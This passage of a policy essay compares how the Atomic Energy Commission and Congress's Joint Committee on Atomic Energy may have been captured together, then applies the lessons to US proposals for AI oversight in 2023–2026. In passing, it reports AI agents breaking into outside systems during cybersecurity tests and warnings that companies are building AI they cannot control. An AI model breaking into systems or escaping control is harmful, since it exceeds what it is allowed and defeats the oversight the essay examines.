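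Carpenter and Moss define capture as requiring that industry divert policy "consistently or repeatedly". The evidence supports a charge of weak capture for some rules, particularly those on siting, but not the charge that industry controlled both the agency and the committee. The case against the committee is weaker than the case against the agency. Carpenter and Moss list the usual means of influencing legislators, including campaign contributions, blocs of votes, useful information and perhaps the hope of a later job. Common Cause would have needed to connect some of these to particular committee decisions.

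### How the two could fail together

The committee and the agency could also have made the same mistakes without any pressure from industry. They might have relied on the same information, gained from the same spending and jobs, or believed the same things. These possibilities are easy to confuse but call for different remedies.

Shared information is the easiest explanation to document. The committee borrowed AEC staff, heard the AEC as its main witness, and depended on it for most of its knowledge of individual reactors. When the AEC kept the Idaho cooling experiments quiet, the committee could not judge them. But it had other sources when it wanted them, and heard from dissenting physicists in 1949 and a dissenting commissioner in 1956. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg's letter gave the committee enough reason to ask for the new casualty figures, but it did not ask, so its dependence on the AEC does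 not fully explain what it didn't know.

The evidence on careers and electoral interests is more mixed. James Ramey went from committee staff director to AEC commissioner, and Craig Hosmer led an industry lobby, the American Nuclear Energy Council, after leaving the House. Neither move proves that the man had favoured his future employer, though the prospect of such jobs could discourage criticism.

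Members also had constituents who worked for the AEC. In 1974 at least five of the committee's nine senators came from states with a major AEC site:

- Henry Jackson of Washington, which had the Hanford plutonium works;
- Howard Baker of Tennessee, which had Oak Ridge;
- Joseph Montoya of New Mexico, which had the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories;
- Alan Bible of Nevada, which had the main weapons test site;
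- Peter Dominick of Colorado, which had the Rocky Flats weapons plant.

That is probably more than a random choice of states would have produced. These senators had a good reason to protect the AEC's budget, as Green and Rosenthal expected of the committee's members, but it is less clear that they had a reason to want lax regulation of private power plants. Clinton Anderson also represented New Mexico, and he fought the AEC harder over the Fermi reactor than anyone else in Congress. Baker tried to take safety research away from Milton Shaw, whose decisions had angered scientists at Oak Ridge, so he was looking after a home-state laboratory and asking for better safety research at the same time. John Pastore, the committee's chairman in its last years, firmly supported the programme even though his state, Rhode Island, had no large AEC site.

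Shared beliefs explain more of the record than a common source of information or home-state spending. The committee fought the AEC over secrecy, public ownership and the chairman's powers, but seldom over whether nuclear power should expand. A common source of information does not explain that pattern, because the committee had plenty of information and used it aggressively when it disagreed with the AEC. Home-state spending does not explain Pastore's support for nuclear power.

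These beliefs may also have outlasted the institutions. Several years after the Joint Committee's abolition, Lichter, in *nuclear power decision makers speak*, described how public opinion had soured on nuclear power and oversight had become much tougher. But he warned against concluding too easily that decision makers had become as wary of reactors as ordinary people. Even if officials remained more favorable to nuclear power than the public, that would not show where their beliefs came from, since people who dislike reactors rarely choose careers regulating them.

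Industry can also shape what officials believe. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture and accept that officials may not notice it, but they still require evidence that firms set out to change the officials' thinking for private gain, at the public's expense. In this case the central belief was older than the industry, though companies later had good reason to encourage such views.

### What evidence would settle it

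Drafts and letters would be the most useful evidence on industry's influence. Mazuzan and Walker compared the Atomic Industrial Forum's text with the AEC's, so they could show how the Forum had influenced the siting rules. Historians could do the same for other rules and for the committee's bills. The case for capture would be much stronger if company language regularly appeared in official drafts soon after a private meeting. Evidence that officials had usually settled on a policy before the companies asked for it would favour the explanation of a shared mission.

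The influence of home-state interests can also be tested. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) published a list of its members since 1945 and of the other committees its members at the time sat on. A researcher could compare this list with the AEC's spending in each state, then check whether members with large local sites were easier on the agency in hearings and whether a state lost contracts after its member left the committee.

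Camilleri, in *The State and Nuclear Power*, compares the United States with Britain, France, West Germany, Sweden and Brazil, and concludes that state intervention was often less than effective. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (2024), which compares lawsuits against nuclear power in four of these countries in the 1970s, finds that political centralization helped determine how much opponents used the courts and what they achieved there. A study of the United States and Japan that Benson cites similarly attributes the vigour of the American dispute partly to the many institutions that could block a decision. These findings support Baumgartner and Jones's emphasis on venues, at least as an explanation of how opponents gained influence.

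France's experience counts against the view that private utilities were the driving force. In 1974 it committed to a very large nuclear programme, with a state-owned electricity company as the buyer and very little involvement by parliament. French officials evidently did not need private utilities or a joint committee to persuade them, though private manufacturers stood to gain there too.

Britain would be a better test of the dual mandate. Its government continued to promote nuclear power, but after a fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 it set up a separate inspectorate for commercial reactors, about 15 years before the United States created the NRC. If the inspectors' files from the 1960s showed that they refused designs or sites the AEC would have accepted, combining promotion and regulation in one agency would look like a large part of the American problem. If the inspectors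 were as accommodating as the AEC, the more likely cause would be a belief in nuclear power shared across both governments.

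## 2023–2026: AI oversight proposals and what the nuclear case shows about them

Britain gave reactor safety to a separate inspectorate while its nuclear industry was young, and the United States waited until about 50 plants were running to separate it. Congress has not yet decided whether to give the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) to a separate regulator. As of December 2026, no federal agency licenses AI models before release, and no single congressional committee is responsible for them.

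Proposals for an AI agency go back at least to May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested one to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senators there supported the idea, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever before coming to "plead with us to regulate them". In 2024, a Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, but no major safety law followed.

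Events in 2026 made the question more urgent. In July AI agents, programs that carry out many steps without human prompting, broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In September a researcher left Anthropic, a leading AI company, warning that it and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control. In November Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress meets in January 2027.

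President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. His Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, and in September he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord that relies mainly on auditors.

### The centre and the task force

The nearest thing to a federal AI safety agency is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models. Companies submit to its tests voluntarily. Its name recently changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI."

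The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes a weak institution. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April the administration dismissed its director within days of hiring him. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked the staff to report to it informally.

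CAISI has no statute of its own. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He wanted the force to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, and to protect all Americans' interests, according to the announcement quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The force has 120 days to report on the risks. Under its charter, it must also cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation and examine whether AI companies should have to report security breaches to the government,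 according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force advises the President and coordinates agencies, but it cannot license anything. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorized it.

### What members of Congress want

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called in September for a new regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation, as Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported. He also plans a Human Control Over AI Act. The bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties, according to Stan's (2026) *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

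Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also impose a pause on other advanced systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the House bill's threshold for the pause as 10²⁵ computing operations in training, which the department's secretary would adjust every year. Nobody could train or modify a system above the threshold until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy one.

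Other members want a new committee. On 9 September, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties for a bipartisan select committee, starting with the next Congress. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on 24 September. His committee would hold hearings, recommend policy and "complement, not displace" the existing committees (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

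In November John Hickenlooper of Colorado (not the Iowa senator who investigated the AEC in 1949) pressed the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader to accept a select committee that would consolidate discussion of AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, supported the idea but spoke of a joint committee, and that Ron Wyden wanted to see the specifics. It also reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI out of his committee and others "makes no sense". Schumer won the leadership on 1 December and has not said whether he supports the idea.

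Outside Congress, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has also proposed a joint committee. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* is about automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors.

The table compares the official bodies and the lawmakers' proposals with the Joint Committee and the AEC. "Unstated" marks a point not settled in the sponsors' public statements or press accounts.

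| Body or proposal | Promotional duties | Power to legislate or license | Exclusive jurisdiction | Independent technical information | Routes for outside challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC and Joint Committee, 1954–74 | Yes | The AEC licensed; the committee wrote the bills | Yes | Committee staff, but mostly from the AEC | Licensing hearings and courts |
| CAISI | "Advancing Innovation" is in its name | None | No | Its own tests, if companies cooperate | Few while its reports stay unpublished |
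| Super Intelligence Force | Keeping America in the lead | None; it makes recommendations | No; it coordinates agencies | Draws on agencies and outside participants | Consultation with public groups; no formal right |
| Khanna's agency | Unstated | Would regulate; details unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Sanders-Casar department | Unstated | Would write rules and approve systems | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
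| Gallego and Luján committees | Luján wants to "drive its benefits" | Luján: recommendations; power over bills unstated | Luján: no; Gallego: unstated | Luján would bring in experts; sources unstated | Luján: hearings; otherwise unstated |
| Hickenlooper committee | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

So far nobody has openly asked for a second Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. But the proposals leave unspecified most of the features that made the first one powerful, and a short resolution in January could settle several of them with little debate. Hardly anyone in Congress discussed the original committee when it was being created in 1946, either.

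### Who should regulate

The Commerce Department is the closest present-day parallel to the AEC. It promotes American business, houses the government's AI evaluators, and decides which advanced chips companies may export. Its record on chips gives reason to doubt that one department should do all three. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

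Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the company's intent and action are clear enough, and policy moved in the direction it wanted. It is harder to tell whether the policy moved away from the public interest, because a supporter of the sales could argue that they keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. The President may also have favoured the sales regardless of what the company did. None of this concerns the safety of AI models, so it is evidence about the department rather than about CAISI's staff.

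The nuclear case still supports moving AI evaluation to a body that has no duty to promote the industry. The AEC argued against such a move that experts were scarce and a separate agency would lose touch with them. That objection also applies to the AI laboratories, since a new regulator would have to hire from a small group of people whom the companies can pay far more.

The Sanders-Casar bill makes this problem worse by tying the length of the pause to the department's staffing. The companies would want the department open as quickly as possible and could offer their own employees to fill it. A President who disliked the law would also want it open quickly, and would nominate the secretary. The pause might therefore end with a department full of people who did not believe in it. Congress could reduce the risk by specifying in the bill what expertise and independence the senior staff must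 have, though that would lengthen the pause.

An agency that only regulates may also grow too cautious, as supporters of nuclear power say the NRC has. A department that would begin by halting all advanced development runs this risk. But CAISI in 2026 has the opposite problem, because it cannot refuse permission for anything and does not publish its reports.

The timing of approval matters as much as who gives it. Under the AEC's two-step licensing, a company didn't have to prove its reactor was safe until it had built it. Once its pause ends, the Sanders-Casar bill would require federal approval before a model is deployed. By that stage the company has already paid for training, which is the expensive part. The July break-ins happened during testing, so a check at deployment would have come too late to prevent them.

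Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November that would start earlier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it would require a risk assessment before a company trained an advanced model or used it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, not slowed. On timing, though, Amodei's outline takes better account of the AEC's experience than Casar's bill does.

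Separating promotion from safety at the agency level may also fail if those one level up are responsible for both. All five AEC commissioners were responsible for both, whatever their divisions did. An evaluator who reports to a White House committed to American leadership in AI is in a similar position. Supporters of the new reporting arrangement say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre, which has $10 million a year and no permanent head, could use both, but Congress could provide the money without the arrangement.

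### How many committees

Luján's proposal would not recreate the Joint Committee's monopoly, because the existing committees would keep their bills. Hickenlooper's aim of consolidating the discussion is more ambiguous, and Cruz evidently took it as a threat to his own committee. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker, had declined to rule out a select panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

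These chairmen may be thinking mainly of their own power, but several of them competing over AI would give critics more committees to turn to. Opponents of the AEC got a hearing after 1969 partly because of such rivalry.

Ten committees could hold hearings on AI without any of them passing a law, and Congress's record since 2023 gives this worry some support. The Associated Press's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, told a House roundtable in April that he had no faith in Congress to put "common sense guardrails in place". Luján thinks task forces and caucuses have educated members but cannot replace a lasting body with its own expertise.

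It is less clear that the number of committees is what has stopped Congress from acting. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the votes a strong bill would need. Sixty senators can end a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. With the majorities that Lau and colleagues give, and every Democrat in favour, the remaining votes would be

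60 − 56 = 4 Republican senators to end a filibuster

67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators and 290 − 259 = 31 Republican representatives to override a veto

Merging committees would not supply any of these votes. A coordinating committee could help a little by noticing when two committees were drafting incompatible rules. The Sanders-Casar bill, for example, went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which have quite different interests.

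A select committee that investigates and recommends, but leaves bills with the existing committees, would therefore keep most of what is useful in both arrangements. Keeping it to that role would be difficult. The Joint Committee became dominant without anyone planning it. If Senate leaders routinely sent every AI bill to the new committee, or if it alone received secret briefings about AI, other senators would soon have to rely on what it told them. An end date would force Congress to reconsider the committee after a few years.

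A joint committee carries more risk than a Senate one because the same small group would serve both chambers. That does little harm if the group only gathers evidence, but if it also wrote the bills, the House and the Senate would again be voting on one proposal that only that group had examined.

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a temporary commission of officials and private experts, like those that Congress set up after the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. Because it dissolves after reporting, such a commission has no programme or budget to defend, but it also cannot make anyone follow its advice. Congress did not create the joint committee for intelligence that the September 11 commission proposed.

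### Whose experts

Congress closed its technology think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, after Republicans under Newt Gingrich won the House. Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding it in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. The nuclear case supports him with a qualification: the Joint Committee had its own experts, but they depended on the AEC for most of their information and did less than outsiders to expose the doubts about emergency cooling.

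Congress's new AI experts could end up in the same position, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which a bipartisan group of House members launched in November, plans to rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies when an AI system malfunctions. That would be the quickest way to find out what happened, but Congress's first account of an accident might then come from the company responsible.

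People who have worked in an industry do not necessarily speak for it. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, according to Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and many of the AEC's best-informed critics worked in its laboratories. Whether an expert still depends on the company matters more. A congressional adviser who has sold her shares and does not expect to return has much less reason to avoid criticizing the company than one on a year's leave. A rule against owning shares would be easy to write, although it would deter some good candidates.

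Experts also need access to what they are evaluating, and AI companies have more control over that access than reactor manufacturers had. Amodei and Altman have both promoted the work of independent evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit what these evaluators see and can end the arrangement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates why access matters with the example of an evaluator who asks an agent to book a flight. An evaluator who checks only the booking may conclude that the agent did well, even though the record of every step might show a serious mistake.

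A company that shared an AI model's test scores but withheld the full records would leave Congress with the kind of gap in information that Milton Shaw's division left in the Idaho reports on emergency cooling.

The 1957 law that made the ACRS's reports public offers a partial model. Amodei's outline includes evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". They would resemble the ACRS if a statute protected their posts and required them to publish, but they will be closer to consultants if they stay on a contract that the company can cancel. Publication would need some limits, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could be dangerous.

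Congress can also question the companies directly, and Wiblin suggests hearings at which employees would say under oath which models their companies are training, how much computing power they use, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. This power is of little use unless members want the answers. In 1965 the Joint Committee had the right to demand the AEC's new accident estimates but accepted a letter instead.

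### Courts, states and dissenting staff

The AEC's opponents won the Calvert Cliffs case because Congress had written a procedure into law and the AEC had not followed it. Nobody can bring such a case over the White House accord, because it is voluntary, or over CAISI's neglect of its duties, because no statute assigns them. Writing those duties into law would open AI oversight to challenge as much as any new committee would.

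But courts are slow. The Fermi case lasted nearly five years from the construction permit to the Supreme Court's decision, and the company kept building throughout. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a ruling on one model would usually come after the company had replaced it. Lawsuits are better suited to general rules, and they are also useful after harm has occurred. Senator Josh Hawley said in 2023 that he wanted it to be "abundantly clear" that people could sue AI companies. The Price-Anderson Act limited reactor companies' liability before most of them had built anything.

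Trahan is rewriting the proposed FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one, Politico reported in November. Minnesota argued unsuccessfully for a similar rule in its dispute with the AEC over radiation limits. Trahan's Republican co-author, Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued against state rules before a House subcommittee in January, saying that a patchwork of laws favours large companies because they can afford to comply with all of them (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). This is a fair point, since much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a firm's size. Trahan's version would also let the strictest large state set the rule for everyone in practice, since few companies would build a separate model for California. But the AEC adopted limits close to Minnesota's soon after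 resisting them, which suggests that a state can improve a federal rule even when it loses. One compromise would let states go further for a few years, until Congress could see which of their rules had worked.

States can also regulate the electricity and water used by data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They can do this for reasons unrelated to what the AI does, just as they could regulate nuclear plants for reasons other than radiation. Local opposition could therefore slow AI development without making any model safer.

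The last group worth protecting is staff who disagree with their employers. In 1976 the Joint Committee heard from three General Electric engineers only after they had resigned, and in 2026 it took a resignation at Anthropic to get the attention of many members of Congress. The former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISI's reporting arrangement asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protections might attract enough bipartisan support to survive a veto, though he admits the signs are unclear.

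Dissenters can be wrong, and a regulator that halted work at every warning would achieve little. Luján wrote in his letter that the warnings deserve serious examination but that Congress should not assume every prediction is correct. Even John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who had a good case for lower radiation limits, probably overestimated the deaths radiation would cause. Protecting dissent works best when someone independent can check the claims, which is another reason for Congress to have its own experts.

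### Differences that make joint capture less likely

The AEC and the Joint Committee could fail together only because there was one agency and one committee. AI has no such single agency or committee. Luján lists national security, biotechnology, energy, communications, financial markets and the workforce among the fields involved, and each has committees that will not readily give up jurisdiction. This is probably the most important advantage AI oversight has over the nuclear case, though a careless reorganization could remove it.

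Secrecy was also stronger in the atomic programme than it is in the AI industry, and in 1954 most people who understood reactors worked for the government or its contractors. AI companies keep trade secrets, but they sell access to many of their models. University researchers can test those models and publish the results, while critics of the AEC had no reactors to test. Outside researchers still cannot test models that the companies use only internally.

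The AI industry is also divided. Amodei wants binding rules, other companies have proposed less, and some of their employees want a ban. In the nuclear industry, such disagreements became public only after a detailed examination of emergency cooling in 1972.

Finally, the public is paying attention to AI. In a September AP-NORC poll, reported in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. In the 1950s, most members of Congress could leave atomic energy to their colleagues without their constituents noticing. Bernstein would have predicted that the public would lose interest in AI once a regulator existed, but that the companies would keep paying attention.

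### Differences that make it likelier

Much of the information about reactors was in the AEC's files, which critics could eventually request under the Freedom of Information Act. The equivalent AI records belong to private companies, which the act does not cover. A committee with the right to be "fully and currently informed" by CAISI would therefore learn only what the companies had chosen to show CAISI. A duty to report incidents would have to apply to the companies directly. Trahan's bill would extend such reporting, and the Super Intelligence Force is considering a narrower version.

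The government has also acquired its own interests in the industry. In January, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, criticized the administration for taking financial stakes in technology companies such as Intel. Trump regards AI as an engine of the stock market. The AEC wanted reactors to succeed because that was its mission. A government that owns shares in technology companies also has a financial reason to want them to succeed.

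Putting the director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy may bring back some of the secrecy that surrounded atomic energy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the arrangement treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion, to the detriment of consumer protection and civil rights. Some secrecy is justified when a model can break into computer systems. The Joint Committee's history suggests that only the dangerous details should be secret, and that more than one committee should see them.

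Leaders of both parties want the United States to stay ahead in AI, above all of China, much as the Joint Committee's members wanted to beat the Soviet Union to nuclear power. Trump often says so. Obernolte, the sponsor of the CAISI bill, called it "imperative" in January that any federal framework keep the country in the lead. Schumer's spokeswoman promised in November to address serious risks while "keeping America at the forefront of innovation". A legislator can sincerely want both safety and the lead, as Chet Holifield did. But when a safety measure would reduce the country's lead, the committee and the agency may both prefer to avoid examining the risks closely, even if no company has asked them to.

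Home-state interests could strengthen this tendency. At the April roundtable, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised the industry and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. The question was ordinary for a representative, but he asked it at a meeting of an oversight subcommittee.

The companies are also far stronger than the utilities that the AEC had to coax into buying reactors. They are already rich and already lobby, and Nvidia began looking for Democratic lobbyists after the November elections. People from technology and venture capital also hold office already. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, and the force's outside participants include the technology investor David Sacks. Their careers do not prove that they favour the industry, any more than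 James Ramey's did.

A request for regulation is not proof of good faith either. Stigler expected established firms to welcome rules that kept out competitors, and a costly testing requirement could do that. Amodei's waiting period would also restrain Anthropic, which is evidence against that motive, though smaller rivals might find the rest of his outline harder to afford. A comparison of drafts exposed the Atomic Industrial Forum's part in the 1962 siting rules. Anyone can likewise compare Amodei's outline with the bills as they appear, because he published it before the new Congress met. Companies' private proposals will be harder to trace unless committees publish the drafts they receive.
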